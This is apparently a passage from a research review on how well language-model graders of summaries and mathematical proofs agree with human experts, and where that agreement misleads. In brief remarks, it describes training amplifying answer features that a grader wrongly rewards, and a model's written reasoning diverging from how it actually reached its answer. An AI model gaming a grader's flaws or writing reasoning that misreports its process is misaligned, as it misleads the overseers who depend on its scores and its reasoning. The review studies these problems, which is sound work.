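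For matters of taste, Elangovan and colleagues propose another statistic, the binned Jensen–Shannon divergence. It groups items by their median human rating and measures how much the distribution of the grader's ratings differs from that of the human ratings in each group, with 0 meaning no difference. They also plot the two distributions side by side. One chart shows that Mistral Large, rating summaries for coherence from 1 to 5, never gave a 1 and hardly ever gave a 5, though the median human rating was 5 for over 24% of the summaries. Because grouping can hide occasional large errors on single items, they suggest using this statistic alongside correlations.

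### Reliable ratings of the wrong thing

The noise correction assumes that individual errors cancel out as more people rate the same work, an assumption Pieper and Voran call "the bedrock of all subjective tests". But errors that raters share do not cancel. Schmitt and colleagues note that model outputs often cover one false step with a confident phrase such as "well-known result". If every expert on a panel missed such steps, their ratings would be highly reliable and wrong, and a grader with the same weakness would correlate with them better than a perfect grader would. Bavaresco, Bernardi and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs instead of Human Judges?*, likewise warn that people and models may appear to agree only because they have similar biases.

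Narayanan shows how completely reliability can miss this problem. The study uses SummEval, a dataset of 1,600 summaries that 16 systems wrote of 100 news articles. Three experts and five crowdworkers rated every summary from 1 to 5 on four qualities. Narayanan had one grader, Qwen2.5-32B, score the same summaries and compared its scores with each panel's average. The correlations were:

| Who is compared | Coherence | Consistency | Fluency | Relevance |
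|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grader and experts | 0.57 | 0.61 | 0.43 | 0.59 |
| Grader and crowd | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.07 |
| Experts and crowd | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.07 |
| One crowdworker and the other four | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.62 | 0.61 |

So someone could use the same scores to claim that the grader agrees moderately well with people or that it hardly agrees with them at all. On all four qualities, the gap between the panels was far larger than sampling error could explain.

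Correcting for noise in the ratings does little to raise the grader's correlations. The crowd's average ratings have reliabilities of about 0.82 to 0.83, and the experts' range from 0.71 to 0.96, so both panels look consistent. For coherence, the correction raises the grader's correlation with the crowd from 0.030 to 0.033.

Narayanan tested several other explanations:

- **A weak grader.** The experts predicted the crowd's ratings no better than the grader did. Across six sizes of Qwen model, from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, average correlation with the experts rose from 0.13 to 0.55, with a dip at 3 billion. Correlation with the crowd, averaged over the four qualities, never exceeded 0.053.
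- **Careless crowdworkers.** Random ratings would not let one crowdworker predict the others at above 0.6.
- **A general impression.** The crowdworkers might have rated overall quality four times instead of four separate qualities. But their overall scores had a correlation of only 0.068 with the experts' overall scores.
- **Length.** The crowd's ratings were almost unrelated to the length of the summary.

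The article being summarized explained 11% to 16% of the variation in the crowd's ratings, compared with about 6% expected by chance. The system that wrote the summary explained about 1%, which is no more than chance, but it explained 18% to 34% of the variation in the experts' ratings. The crowd's ratings are therefore of little use for deciding which system writes better summaries, which is the purpose of the dataset. Narayanan suggests this calculation as a quick check on any panel that people use to rank systems. A panel that fails the check can't support the ranking, though passing doesn't rule out that it is measuring the wrong quality.

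The study does not show why the panels differ or that the experts are right. The crowdworkers rated once, anonymously, while the experts rated twice and could see one another's first scores before the second round. Krippendorff's alpha among the experts rose from 0.41 in the first round to 0.71 in the second, compared with 0.49 for the crowd. The formula for the ceiling assumes independent ratings, so the 0.453 in the worked example is probably higher than it would be for experts who had not seen each other's scores.

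Narayanan used only one dataset, one family of models and one prompt. Of the 13 datasets considered, only SummEval met every requirement for this comparison, including separate ratings of the same items by two identifiable groups, enough raters in each group, and texts from more than one system. The texts are news summaries, so the result is a reason for caution about the method of validation, but it doesn't show how far panels would differ on proofs or code. In machine translation, Freitag and colleagues had already found in 2021 that professional translators and crowdworkers ranked systems quite differently.

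Bavaresco and colleagues compared 11 models with human ratings in 20 datasets. Where the ratings were on a graded scale, every model correlated better with non-experts than with experts. Their averages mix different tasks, while Narayanan compared two panels on the same texts, so the results don't directly contradict each other. But they don't establish a general rule about which group a grader will match more closely.

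Inglis and colleagues also found that applied mathematicians were more likely than pure mathematicians to call the calculus argument valid. A panel drawn from one group could be quite consistent and still accept proofs that the other group would reject. Anyone reporting a correlation with experts therefore needs to describe who the experts were, what instructions they had and whether they worked independently.

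### Work with no single right rating

Experts sometimes disagree without any of them being wrong. A proof that relies on an obscure published theorem might be complete enough for a research paper but not for an exam. An expert who hasn't been told which standard to apply could reasonably pass or fail it, but the grading form allows only one answer.

Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* that making raters choose one label when more than one is reasonable distorts the validation of graders. Suppose a person and a model both think that "toxic" and "not toxic" are reasonable labels for a comment. If the person picks one and the model picks the other, they are counted as disagreeing even though they see the comment the same way. Guerdan and colleagues prove that researchers cannot recover the ratings people consider reasonable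 from their forced choices unless the instructions specify which label to choose in every such case.

One study tested nine models on 11 rating tasks. The usual way to choose a grader is by its agreement with people who had to pick a single option for each item. The study found that this could select a grader that performed up to 31% worse than the one chosen by the study's own method. In an earlier version with eight models, the usual method ranked Claude 3.5 Sonnet first on a toxicity task and Mistral Small seventh, although Mistral Small was the best at reproducing people's decisions about what to filter out.

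These losses are partly hypothetical. The datasets contained only people's forced choices, so Guerdan and colleagues simulated which other ratings people would have accepted, under a range of assumptions. They could measure this directly for the models, and the results varied widely. When a model chose the negative label for a summary's fluency, the estimated probability that it also rated the positive label as reasonable ranged from 0.1 to 0.53 across models.

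Guerdan and colleagues first recommend writing instructions that say what to do when more than one rating seems right, for instance by adding a clearly defined "maybe". Where that isn't possible, they recommend asking raters to mark every rating they find reasonable. The evaluator can then calculate how often people and the grader include each option, and average the squared differences. If ratings already exist in which raters had to pick one option, they suggest collecting both kinds of rating for a small sample. In their experiments, having both for 100 items worked almost as well as having both for every item. If even that is impossible, they recommend using Kullback–Leibler divergence to compare the full distribution of people's choices with the grader's, instead of reducing each item to a majority vote.

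For proofs, better instructions could state which results a solution may cite without proving them and what score a sound argument with a missing detail should get. The DeepSeek marking scheme already gives such an argument 0.5.

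## Ranking models versus grading single answers

Premise 3 is that the grader agrees with experts at the level its use requires, either on models' average scores or on each single answer. The DeepMind grader is a good test of this premise because Luong and colleagues measured its agreement with experts at both levels.

### The IMO-Bench results

The grader is part of IMO-Bench, a set of three benchmarks at the level of the International Mathematical Olympiad. IMO-AnswerBench has 400 problems with short answers. IMO-ProofBench has 60 problems that need a full proof, half of them basic and half advanced, with marking guidelines for each. IMO-GradingBench, the source of Grayzel's 1,000 proofs, tests how well models grade proofs of the advanced problems.

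ProofAutoGrader, the prompted Gemini 2.5 Pro grader for IMO-ProofBench, scores each proof as correct (7), almost correct (6), partial progress (1) or incorrect (0), while experts could give any whole number from 0 to 7.

Luong and colleagues measured system-level correlation by averaging each model's scores over the 30 problems in a set, once with the experts' scores and once with the grader's, and correlating the two lists of averages. They did this for 14 public models and 170 internal systems from DeepMind's preparation for the 2025 olympiad. At the item level, they gave five models the proofs in IMO-GradingBench one at a time and asked them to assign each to one of the four categories. The models were given only the problem and the proof.

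| Level | Work graded | Reference and guidelines? | Agreement with experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| System | 14 public models, basic problems | Yes | Correlation of 0.96 |
| System | 14 public models, advanced problems | Yes | Correlation of 0.93 |
| System | 170 internal systems, advanced problems | Yes | Correlation of 0.87 |
| Item | 1,000 single proofs, advanced problems | No | Same category for 44% to 54% of proofs |

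OpenAI's o3 was the most accurate model, getting 54.0% of the categories right. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the model behind ProofAutoGrader, was the least accurate at 44.3%. Random guessing would get 25% right. On average, the five models' scores were between 1.3 and 2.1 points away from the experts'.

Grading single answers is much easier when the grader only has to compare a final answer with a key. Another grader built on Gemini 2.5 Pro does this for IMO-AnswerBench and agreed with people on 791 of 800 answers.

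### What explains the gap

Luong and colleagues give two reasons why the item-level results look so much worse. Averaging over 30 problems smooths out errors in individual scores, and ProofAutoGrader had a reference solution and guidelines that the five models lacked.

*Hyperagents* (2026), a paper about AI agents that improve themselves, reports a run of the ProofAutoGrader prompt, with reference solutions and guidelines, on all 1,000 single proofs. OpenAI's o4-mini put 56.1% of them in the right category, compared with the 47.3% that Luong and colleagues measured for the same model without the extra material. The nine-point difference is only a rough estimate of the material's effect, because the two runs may have used different settings. Even with the reference solutions and guidelines, o4-mini put 44% of the proofs in the wrong category.

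The table also compares two different statistics, and grading a proof one point off lowers accuracy much more than correlation. Grayzel allows a fairer comparison, with correlations for single proofs from the same benchmark. Three cheap models that had the reference solution but not the guidelines reached Spearman correlations of 0.70 to 0.74, and taking the median of their three scores raised the correlation to 0.77. On a sample of 200 proofs, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro reached 0.70 to 0.72, slightly higher than the cheap models on the same sample.

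The gap is therefore smaller than the accuracy figures suggest, with correlations of roughly 0.7 and 0.93. It is still large, since a correlation of 0.7 accounts for about half of the variation in the experts' scores and 0.93 accounts for 86%. Single proofs were also hard to grade in other work. *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* (Ospanov, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models, and none matched the 0.89 correlation between two experts.

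### How wrong scores can produce accurate averages

Luong and colleagues also compared ProofAutoGrader with the experts on each of the 840 solutions that the 14 public models wrote. The most common confusion was between "incorrect" and "partial", partly because the models solved few of the advanced problems, where they earned an average of 17% of the points. This confusion usually changes a score by only one to three points, so it has little effect on a model's average.

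In the o4-mini run in *Hyperagents*, the grader tended to rate good proofs too high and poor ones too low. Of the 162 proofs that experts rated "almost correct", it called 98 correct and agreed with the experts on only 13. Of the 238 that experts rated "partial", it called 137 incorrect and agreed on 47. These errors partly cancel in the average score of a model that writes both kinds of proof.

Some errors are much larger. In one geometry problem, a model found a new solution that the guidelines did not cover. Its main lemma was false as stated because it omitted the condition that a certain segment must have a fixed slope. With that condition added, the lemma's proof was immediate and the rest of the solution was complete, so the expert gave it 6 points. ProofAutoGrader gave it 0 because the lemma was false. This error lowers the model's average over 30 problems by only 0.2 points, but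 it would mislead anyone using the grade to judge this proof. Luong and colleagues therefore recommend that people keep checking individual grades.

### Why averaging raises correlation

A simple example shows how this works. Suppose an expert's score for an answer is the sum of two parts. One is the model's general ability, which varies between models with variance M = 1. The other is how well the model happens to do on that problem, with variance I = 9. The grader's score is the expert's score plus an error with variance E = 10. All three parts are independent of one another, and the experts make no errors. The correlation on single answers is then

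√[(M + I) / (M + I + E)] = √(10/20) ≈ 0.71

If we average each model's scores over n problems, the model's general ability stays the same, but the variances of the other two parts shrink to I/n and E/n. The correlation between the averages is

√[(M + I/n) / (M + I/n + E/n)] = √[(nM + I) / (nM + I + E)]

With 30 problems this is √(39/49), or 0.89. Averaging has removed most of the grader's random error and preserved the differences between the models, but the grader is no better at judging a single answer than before.

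If all the models were equally good, M would be 0 and the correlation would stay at √(9/19), or about 0.69, however many problems we used.

| Variance between models | Single answers | Averages over 30 problems | Averages over 300 problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.71 | 0.89 | 0.98 |
| 0.1 | 0.69 | 0.74 | 0.89 |
| 0 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 |

The variances are invented, but the first row is fairly close to the real results for proofs, which were about 0.7 for single proofs and 0.93 for averages over 30 advanced problems.

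### When the models are similar

A developer usually wants to compare versions of the same model, such as two checkpoints from one training run or the results of two training methods. These versions resemble one another far more than models from different companies do. In the example, cutting the variance between models from 1 to 0.1 lowers the correlation between averages from 0.89 to 0.74, an effect statisticians call restriction of range. The developer would need 300 problems instead of 30 to get back to 0.89.

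Experts gave the 14 public models between 2.9% and 65.7% of the points on the advanced problems. The best model, DeepMind's own gold-medal model, was 28 percentage points ahead of the next and accounts for about 61% of the variation in the experts' averages. If the grader's errors are about the same size for every model, leaving out the best model would lower the correlation from 0.93 to roughly 0.84, and leaving out the best two would lower it to about 0.76.

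These are rough estimates, and removing an unusual system can raise a correlation instead. *Tangled up in BLEU* (2020) found both effects in machine translation metrics. It also found that a few systems of very different quality can make a metric look reliable regardless of how well it scores the others.

The correlation of 0.87 for the internal systems fits this explanation. If the errors stayed the same size, a drop from 0.93 to 0.87 would mean that the variance between models had fallen by about half. But 14 models are too few to be sure the drop is real. The 95% interval around 0.93 runs from about 0.79 to 0.98, and the one around 0.87 runs from 0.83 to 0.90. The 0.87 figure is more useful to a developer because it is more precise and comes from models in development.

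A high correlation can also hide mistakes in ranking the models people most want to compare. On the advanced problems, o3 earned 43 of the 210 points, GPT-5 earned 42, Grok 4 earned 39 and Gemini 2.5 Pro earned 37. One six-point grading error, like the one on the geometry proof, could bring Gemini 2.5 Pro level with o3. It would hardly change the correlation, which mostly reflects the gap between the strongest and weakest models.

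The same problem arises in evaluating summaries and search engines. *Re-Examining System-Level Correlations of Automatic Summarization Evaluation Metrics* (2022) points out that metrics get credit for ranking pairs of systems that are easy to tell apart. It proposes counting only pairs with similar scores, since those are the ones people need help comparing in practice. *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants* (2025) warns that adding more varied systems can raise a language-model judge's correlation even if the judge cannot tell the best ones apart. A developer could do the same for proofs by having experts grade a few closely matched versions of a model and counting how often the learned grader picks the version the experts scored higher.

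### Errors that averaging does not remove

The calculation above assumes that the grader's errors on one model's answers are independent. They are not independent if the grader reacts to a feature that all of the model's answers share. Luong and colleagues report, for instance, that ProofAutoGrader can be too harsh on minor formatting faults and on correct but unconventional solutions. A model that formats its proofs badly could therefore lose points on many problems, and adding more problems would not remove this error from its average score.

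Suppose the grader in the example also has a bias that differs between models, with variance B = 0.5, but is the same for all of one model's answers. This lowers the correlation on single answers only from 0.71 to 0.70, so a test on single answers would probably miss it. On averages over 30 problems, the correlation falls from 0.89 to 0.78. Even with unlimited problems, it could not rise above √[M/(M + B)], which is 0.82. For similar models, with M = 0.1, this limit is 0.41. A grader that does well on single answers may therefore still rank models badly, so people who rank models also need evidence at the system level.

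ProofAutoGrader's general tendency to overestimate scores does not affect a ranking if every model benefits equally. Biases towards particular models do affect it, and they are hard to detect from the ranking alone. *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* (2026) compared five language-model judges with human votes on nine systems. Two judges put 34 of the 36 possible pairs of systems in the same order as people did, two put 30 in the same order, and one put 21. The study then calculated what rankings to expect if each judge's error rate stayed the same but its errors were random. All five results were within the expected range, so a ranking of nine systems was not enough to tell whether a judge's errors were random or favoured certain systems.

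The correlations for ProofAutoGrader also cannot rule out that the grader favours Gemini's proofs, though they are no evidence that it does. Four of the 14 public systems run on Gemini models, as the grader does, and these four include the top three on both sets of problems according to the experts. Favouring Gemini's proofs would mostly raise the scores of systems already at the top, so the correlation could stay high. A better check would compare the grader's average error on Gemini's proofs with its error on other models' proofs.

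### Which uses need which level

A leaderboard needs a grader that agrees with experts on models' overall scores. The correlations of 0.93 and 0.96 are good evidence that ProofAutoGrader can separate strong models from weak ones on problems like these, but much weaker evidence that it can separate models only a few points apart.

Choosing the best of several answers needs agreement at the item level, and specifically among answers to the same problem. Many item-level correlations don't measure this, because they pool answers to all the problems. A grader can do well on a pooled correlation just by giving low scores on hard problems and high scores on easy ones. To avoid this, we can calculate the correlation separately for each problem and then take the average, as *Evaluating Whether LLMs Can Reliably Connect the DOTs?* (2026) does for stories with missing passages:

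r = (1/n) Σ C(Xᵢ, Yᵢ)

Here Xᵢ and Yᵢ are the human and automatic scores for the different models' answers to problem i, and C is the correlation between them.

The two calculations can give very different results. In the worked example, suppose the variance of 9 comes entirely from problem difficulty, which is the same for every model. The pooled correlation is still 0.71. But difficulty does not distinguish two answers to the same problem, so the correlation within each problem is only √(1/11), or 0.30.

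In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, Landesberg (2026) measured this difference on 5,000 chatbot prompts with four answers each. GPT-5 scored every answer from 0 to 100. Its scores had a correlation of 0.47 with the dataset's reference scores across all answers (pooled), but 0.27 among answers to the same prompt. Choosing the highest-scored answer to each prompt gave 21% of the improvement over random choice that perfect choices would have given. This method picked the best answer 31.6% of the time, compared with about 25% for a random choice.

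Ties were part of the problem, because GPT-5 used only about 20 different scores and gave both answers the same score in two thirds of the pairs of answers to the same prompt. When Landesberg asked it to compare two answers directly, it achieved 61% of the possible improvement, compared with 21% when it scored the same pairs one answer at a time. These figures include some deliberately bad answers that were easy to spot, and the prompts were not mathematical. But ProofAutoGrader has only four possible scores, so it would probably also produce many ties among good proofs.

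A grader that chooses well among proofs of the same problem may still accept a bad proof when no good one is available. In *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (2026), model-based graders gave credit to two proofs that official graders at the 2026 olympiad awarded one point each.

Training also needs agreement at the item level, because each reward depends on the score of a single attempt. Landesberg did not test training but notes that it depends on differences in reward between answers to the same prompt. Training averages over a huge number of scores, much as a leaderboard does, so random errors mostly make it slower. Averaging does not remove errors that recur whenever an answer has a certain feature, and if the errors raise the score, training makes that feature more common. A system-level correlation is weak evidence about such errors, since they may be rare in the answers of the models that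 were compared.

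## What a grade of reasoning should measure

Premise 1 refers to "the quality we care about", but a grade for a piece of reasoning could mean any of four things:

1. The final answer is right.
2. Every step is valid.
3. The argument is complete and clear.
4. The written steps are the ones that produced the answer.

Suppose a model has to simplify 16/64. It crosses out the 6 in both numbers and gets 1/4. The answer is right, but the step is invalid, because the same trick turns 12/24 into 1/4 instead of 1/2. If the model only writes "16/64 = 1/4", it makes no invalid step but gives no argument. If it remembers the answer from its training data and then writes that it divided both numbers by 16, the argument is valid and complete, but it is not how the model got the answer.

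Models often reach right answers through invalid arguments. *The Open Proof Corpus* includes solutions to 112 competition problems that have a final answer, and human judges checked the arguments behind the right answers. Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3 had similar accuracy on the answers alone. Also requiring a valid proof lowered Gemini's score by about 8% and o3's by almost 30%.

A proof is valid or invalid however it was found, but people who read a model's reasoning to check what the model is doing need the text to reflect how it got its answer. Experts who grade a written solution see only the text, so a grader's correlation with their scores is no evidence that the text does this. Training can also make the text a less accurate account of how the model worked, as happened when Google accidentally penalised what a model wrote in its reasoning.

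### How experts turn a proof into points

Expert scores for proofs mostly combine validity and completeness. For example, Ospanov and colleagues used a marking scheme from the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad (USAMO). The problem is to prove that, for any fixed positive integers k and d, all the digits of nᵏ in base 2n are greater than d for every large enough odd number n. The scheme gives 1 point for a formula for each digit, 3 for rewriting it in a form that is easy to bound, 2 for the bound, and 1 for finishing the argument, which includes showing that nᵏ has at most k digits.

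A solution that does everything except count the digits gets 6 out of 7. It has a gap but no false step. A solution with a small algebra slip could also get 6, so readers can't tell from the score alone whether a solution is invalid or incomplete.

Other schemes classify errors differently. *QEDBench* (Gonzalez, Amiri Bavandpour and colleagues, 2026) grades proofs on six levels from 0 to 1. A proof with a fundamental logical failure gets 0.25, and one with faults only in its exposition gets 0.9. *AdvancedMathBench* (Kong, Wu and colleagues, 2026) separates fatal errors, which invalidate the whole argument, from recoverable ones, which a small correction would fix. Its experts read past the first error to the end of each proof, because that error is often harmless.

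### The right score for the wrong reasons

A grader can match an expert's score while reporting faults that are not in the proof, so Shao and colleagues trained a second grader to check the first one's criticisms. To measure how common this problem is, Kong and colleagues asked 11 models to judge 888 AI-written proofs in undergraduate and graduate mathematics and explain each verdict. They counted how often a model rejected an invalid proof, and how often its explanation also matched the experts'.

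| Grader | Valid proofs accepted | Invalid proofs rejected | Rejected for matching reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (highest reasoning setting) | 78.9% | 73.3% | 55.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 78.1% | 70.6% | 55.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.0% | 49.0% | 39.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 96.4% | 37.9% | 35.0% |

About a quarter of GPT-5.5's correct rejections came with reasons that did not match the experts'. Across all 11 models, requiring matching reasons lowered the rejection rate by an average of 12.3 percentage points.

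Another model compared the explanations and agreed with human assessments 96.7% of the time. A grader that found a real fault the experts had missed would unfairly lose credit. The proofs are also harder to judge than most, because Kong and colleagues favoured those on which a model gave inconsistent verdicts. But the gap is large enough to show that a matching verdict is weak evidence that the grader found the fault.

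A model grader and experts can also disagree about what kind of error an answer contains. In *GTBench* (2026), a test of graph theory proofs, experts judged that several models had made up or misstated a theorem, but the model grader classified the main error in the same answers as using the wrong method. Someone who used the grader's feedback to revise a proof would probably look for the problem in the wrong place.

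Rewarding a grader for good explanations may also improve its verdicts. Kong and colleagues' grader rejected 67.3% of invalid proofs in a held-out set when they trained it on verdicts alone, and 72.1% when they also rewarded its explanations. But the set had only 94 proofs, and Shao and colleagues found that a similar method did not change the accuracy of their grader's scores.

### Are the best graders as accurate as people?

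In 2025, *The Open Proof Corpus* suggested that they nearly were. Its 13 human judges, who had competed at the International Mathematical Olympiad or reached the last stages of selection for it, marked 5,062 proofs by six models as correct or incorrect. GPT-5's accuracy of 89.3%, mentioned earlier, comes from a test set of 292 of these proofs. The human figure of 90.4% is how often two judges agreed on the same proof. If all the errors are independent, each judge was wrong about 5% of the time and GPT-5 about 6%.

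The test set makes grading look easier than it is. Only 36% of its proofs are correct, so a grader that rejected everything would score about 64%, which is more than GPT-4.1's 61.4%. Mahdavi, Kisacanin and colleagues (2025) also found that superficial features predict the verdicts, in *Scaling Generative Verifiers For Natural Language Mathematical Proof Verification And Selection*. They trained a small classifier on numerical summaries of the text, and it got 75.3% right, compared with 70.6% for Claude Sonnet 4. Such a classifier can use the fact that models often fail at geometry, or that OpenAI's models, which write more correct proofs than the others, separate sections with a row of hyphens. GPT-5 did much better than the classifier, but some of its accuracy could come from the same cues.

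*The Open Proof Corpus* also tested how well four models judged their own proofs, and three were less accurate on those than on any other model's. For example, o3 correctly judged 76.9% of its own proofs and 85% to 88% of each other model's.

Mahdavi and colleagues then used final answers to check whether a grader follows the mathematics, since a solution with a wrong answer can't be valid. They trained a grader on verdicts from *The Open Proof Corpus* and tested it on proofs from other competitions. Experts agreed with 23% of its acceptances before training and 54% afterwards. The researchers also gave it solutions to 19 hard problems with known answers, and half of those solutions had the wrong answer. The share of accepted solutions with wrong answers was 40% before training and 37% afterwards.

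So the grader came to agree with experts much more often but hardly improved at avoiding solutions that were certainly wrong. Mahdavi and colleagues suspect it mostly learned to reject proofs with stylistic faults such as missing justifications.

### Where graders are more lenient than experts

Gonzalez and colleagues tested models as graders of university-level mathematics proofs. Five models wrote more than 1,300 proofs for 272 problems in ten subjects, and 48 experts with doctoral-level training spent over 1,000 hours grading them. Two experts graded each proof where possible, and a third settled disagreements. Seven models then graded the same proofs. A score of 0.9 or more counted as a pass.

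The experts passed 67.7% of the proofs. Llama 4 Maverick passed 90.2%, including about three quarters of those the experts failed. DeepSeek-V3's pass rate was the closest to the experts', at 72.2%, but it passed 39.6% of the proofs they failed and failed 12.3% of the proofs they passed. These errors largely cancelled out in its overall pass rate. GPT-5.2 Pro, which Gonzalez and colleagues consider the strongest grader overall, still passed 38% of the proofs the experts failed.

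Whether the models scored proofs too high or too low depended on the subject. In combinatorics, Llama 4 Maverick's scores averaged 0.36 above the experts' on a scale from 0 to 1, and Qwen 2.5 Max's averaged 0.30 above. In complex analysis, DeepSeek-V3's scores averaged 0.14 below the experts' and Grok 4's averaged 0.15 below. Gonzalez and colleagues think that graders reward combinatorial proofs that merely look rigorous, and penalise proofs in complex analysis for skipping standard steps, even though any specialist would accept the omission.

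If that is right, graders are too lenient about validity and too strict about completeness. Kong and colleagues found both faults in GPT-5.5, which accepted 112 invalid proofs and rejected 95 valid ones, nearly all for things like conventional omissions or harmless choices of notation. Making this grader stricter or more lenient overall would reduce one type of error and increase the other.

*Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (Naik, Shabadi and colleagues, 2026) examines why graders accept flawed proofs. Sometimes a grader repeated the faulty step in its own analysis and approved it. Other times it supplied a missing argument and passed the proof as if the argument had been there. One of the paper's prompts uses this habit by asking the grader to repair the proof and to fail it if the repair is more than trivial.

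Changing the rubric may not help much. Gonzalez and colleagues also gave the graders a stricter rubric, which penalises proofs for using advanced theorems without deriving them. GPT-5.2 Pro's correlation with the experts was 0.69 with the original rubric and 0.67 with the stricter one. They conclude that such instructions have little effect on the model's grading, but the experts had used only the original rubric, so there was no reason to expect the stricter one to improve agreement. The graders' average score for Gemini 3.0 Pro's proofs did fall, from 0.957 to 0.926, but it's hard to say how far it should have fallen without expert scores on the stricter rubric.

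### Proofs with planted errors

Ospanov and colleagues planted errors in correct solutions to the six USAMO 2025 problems to test whether graders would notice them. They picked a target score for each new version and chose errors that would lower its score to that target under the marking scheme. More than half of the errors were logical gaps or misapplied theorems. Two people independently graded the resulting 48 solutions and agreed with a quadratic weighted kappa of 0.76.

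None of the 20 models matched this, even with a reference solution and the marking scheme. DeepSeek-V4-Flash did best, with an average weighted kappa of 0.63 on single attempts. Without either, no model scored above 0.53. The sample is small, and the human graders seem to have come from the team that planted the errors, so outside experts might agree less.

Planted errors also seem harder to grade than natural ones. Without its reasoning mode, Qwen3.5-27B had a weighted kappa of 0.80 on ProofBench, where the proofs are ordinary AI attempts, but only 0.36 on the USAMO solutions. One reason may be that a single fault in an otherwise excellent proof is easy to miss. Tests on ordinary attempts may therefore overstate how well a grader will do once models write polished proofs with few errors.

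Grading each solution repeatedly did not help much, because the grader kept making the same mistakes. Gemini 3 Pro gave the same score in all 16 attempts on 38 of the 48 solutions, and its majority score was 1.4 points too high on average. Ospanov and colleagues got better results by making the model argue for each score from 0 to 7 and then judge which argument held up best. This reduced the average overestimate to 0.3 points and raised the weighted kappa from 0.45 to 0.63.

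### Requiring several graders to agree

Another way to reduce wrong passes is to accept a proof only if several different models pass it. Grayzel tested this with three cheap models, which had a reference solution but no marking scheme, and measured precision and recall. Precision is the share of accepted proofs that experts also passed, and recall is the share of expert-passed proofs that the rule accepted.

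| Rule | DeepMind benchmark: precision | DeepMind benchmark: recall | ProofBench: precision | ProofBench: recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-31B alone | 64.0% | 95.3% | 74.1% | 85.1% |
| GPT-OSS-120B alone | 71.6% | 88.9% | 68.1% | 86.2% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash alone | 81.5% | 81.2% | 78.1% | 60.6% |
| At least two of three pass it | 74.4% | 91.2% | 78.6% | 81.9% |
| All three pass it | 85.5% | 77.7% | 88.7% | 58.5% |

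Requiring unanimity instead of a majority raised precision by 10 to 11 percentage points on both benchmarks, but on ProofBench it rejected over 40% of the good proofs. Grayzel had predicted that unanimity would also agree with experts most often overall. On the 600 proofs set aside to test this, unanimity and the majority rule each agreed with experts 87.3% of the time. Unanimity is therefore worth using when passing a bad proof does more harm than rejecting a good one, as it might when nobody will check the accepted proofs.

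The three models' errors overlap a great deal. Experts failed 659 of the 1,000 proofs in the DeepMind benchmark, and the models passed about 183, 120 and 63 of those. If their errors were independent, all three models would have passed about 3 of the same failed proofs, but they passed 45. Much of this overlap comes from the coarse scoring scale discussed earlier, which affects all three models. Adding a fourth model would probably help less than its individual accuracy suggests.

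Some of these disagreements are about standards. Grayzel had GPT-5.5 re-grade 40 of the cases where the unanimous rule and the experts disagreed, without showing it either verdict. Its grade matched the experts' in 22 cases and the cheap models' in 18. The grade often depended on a technical judgment, such as whether a proof may cite a classical theorem without proving it. Clearer instructions could settle this question of completeness.

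### What a reference solution or marking scheme adds

The evidence on reference solutions is mixed. *The Open Proof Corpus* gave eight graders a correct solution alongside each proof. Their accuracy changed by −2.7 to +4.7 percentage points, and none of the gains was significant. Mahdavi and colleagues likewise found that a rubric or reference proof added little to proof grading. But the o4-mini run in *Hyperagents* did about nine points better with a reference solution and guidelines than o4-mini had done without them.

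One possible explanation is that the first two studies asked only whether a proof was correct, while o4-mini had to put each proof in one of four scoring categories. A marking scheme specifies how much credit a partial result earns, which a grader can't work out from the proof alone. Some of the extra agreement may therefore come from following the examiners' conventions better rather than from finding more errors.

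References can also help a grader in ways that have little to do with checking the argument. When Mahdavi and colleagues gave an untrained grader a rubric for the problems with known answers, the share of its accepted solutions that had the right answer rose from 60% to 92%, presumably because it could compare each solution's answer with the one in the rubric.

A marking scheme can make weaker models grade worse. In the study by Ospanov and colleagues, the scheme and reference solution together raised DeepSeek-V4-Flash's weighted kappa from 0.40 to 0.63 but lowered Qwen3.5-27B's from 0.45 to 0.29. In one example, a solution set up the wrong graph in its first step, which invalidated the rest, and received a human grade of 0. Kimi K2.5 gave it an average of 0.69 without the scheme and 7 out of 7 in every attempt with it.

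Ospanov and colleagues explain that a grading scheme lets the grader award points item by item, so a bad proof can get most of the points if it names the right theorem and follows the right outline. They say that larger models avoid this by taking an early error into account when grading later items. But on the same problem, Gemini 3 Pro, one of the stronger models, usually gave 6 points to a solution that deserved 0. It took off points for the solution's faulty definition, then gave full credit for two later steps that depended on that definition.

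Cheap models seem to benefit from a reference solution on its own. Naik and colleagues gave graders no reference, and smaller models were up to about 10 percentage points less accurate than the best ones. Grayzel gave graders a reference, and two of the three cheap models did as well as the expensive ones. Grayzel suggests that the reference leaves the grader with less work to do. The two studies used different models and pass marks, so this comparison is only suggestive.

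### Problems with no known solution

When a model grades with a reference solution, its agreement with experts is weak evidence of how well it would grade proofs of open problems. Grayzel explicitly makes no claim about grading without a reference, and Ospanov and colleagues note that reviewers of new theorems have no marking scheme.

Tests that withhold the reference are more relevant. In one, by Naik and colleagues, the best grader averaged 87.7% accuracy across valid and invalid proofs. But these were olympiad problems with published solutions, which the model may have seen in training or been able to work out. It couldn't do either for an open problem. Across 11 models, Kong and colleagues found a Spearman correlation of 0.78 between how well a model proved graduate-level problems and how well it rejected invalid proofs of them. This suggests, but doesn't prove, that graders will miss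 more errors on problems they can't solve.

Correct proofs are also rarer on open problems, which lowers precision even if the grader's error rates stay the same. Suppose models write 1,000 attempted proofs and 50 are correct. With the error rates from the DeepMind benchmark, Grayzel's unanimous rule would accept about 39 correct proofs and 65 incorrect ones. Its precision would fall from 85.5% to about 37%, so an accepted proof would probably be wrong. The rule would still be a useful filter, since experts would read 104 proofs instead of 1,000.

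A better test for this use would start with real research, as *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) does. It takes papers whose authors later corrected an error and checks whether a grader points to the result or passage they had to fix. This method needs no reference solution, and it gives credit for finding the right fault, not only for reaching the right verdict. But it can't measure how often a grader raises false alarms about the rest of a paper, because those parts may contain errors that nobody has found yet.

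### Computer-checked proofs

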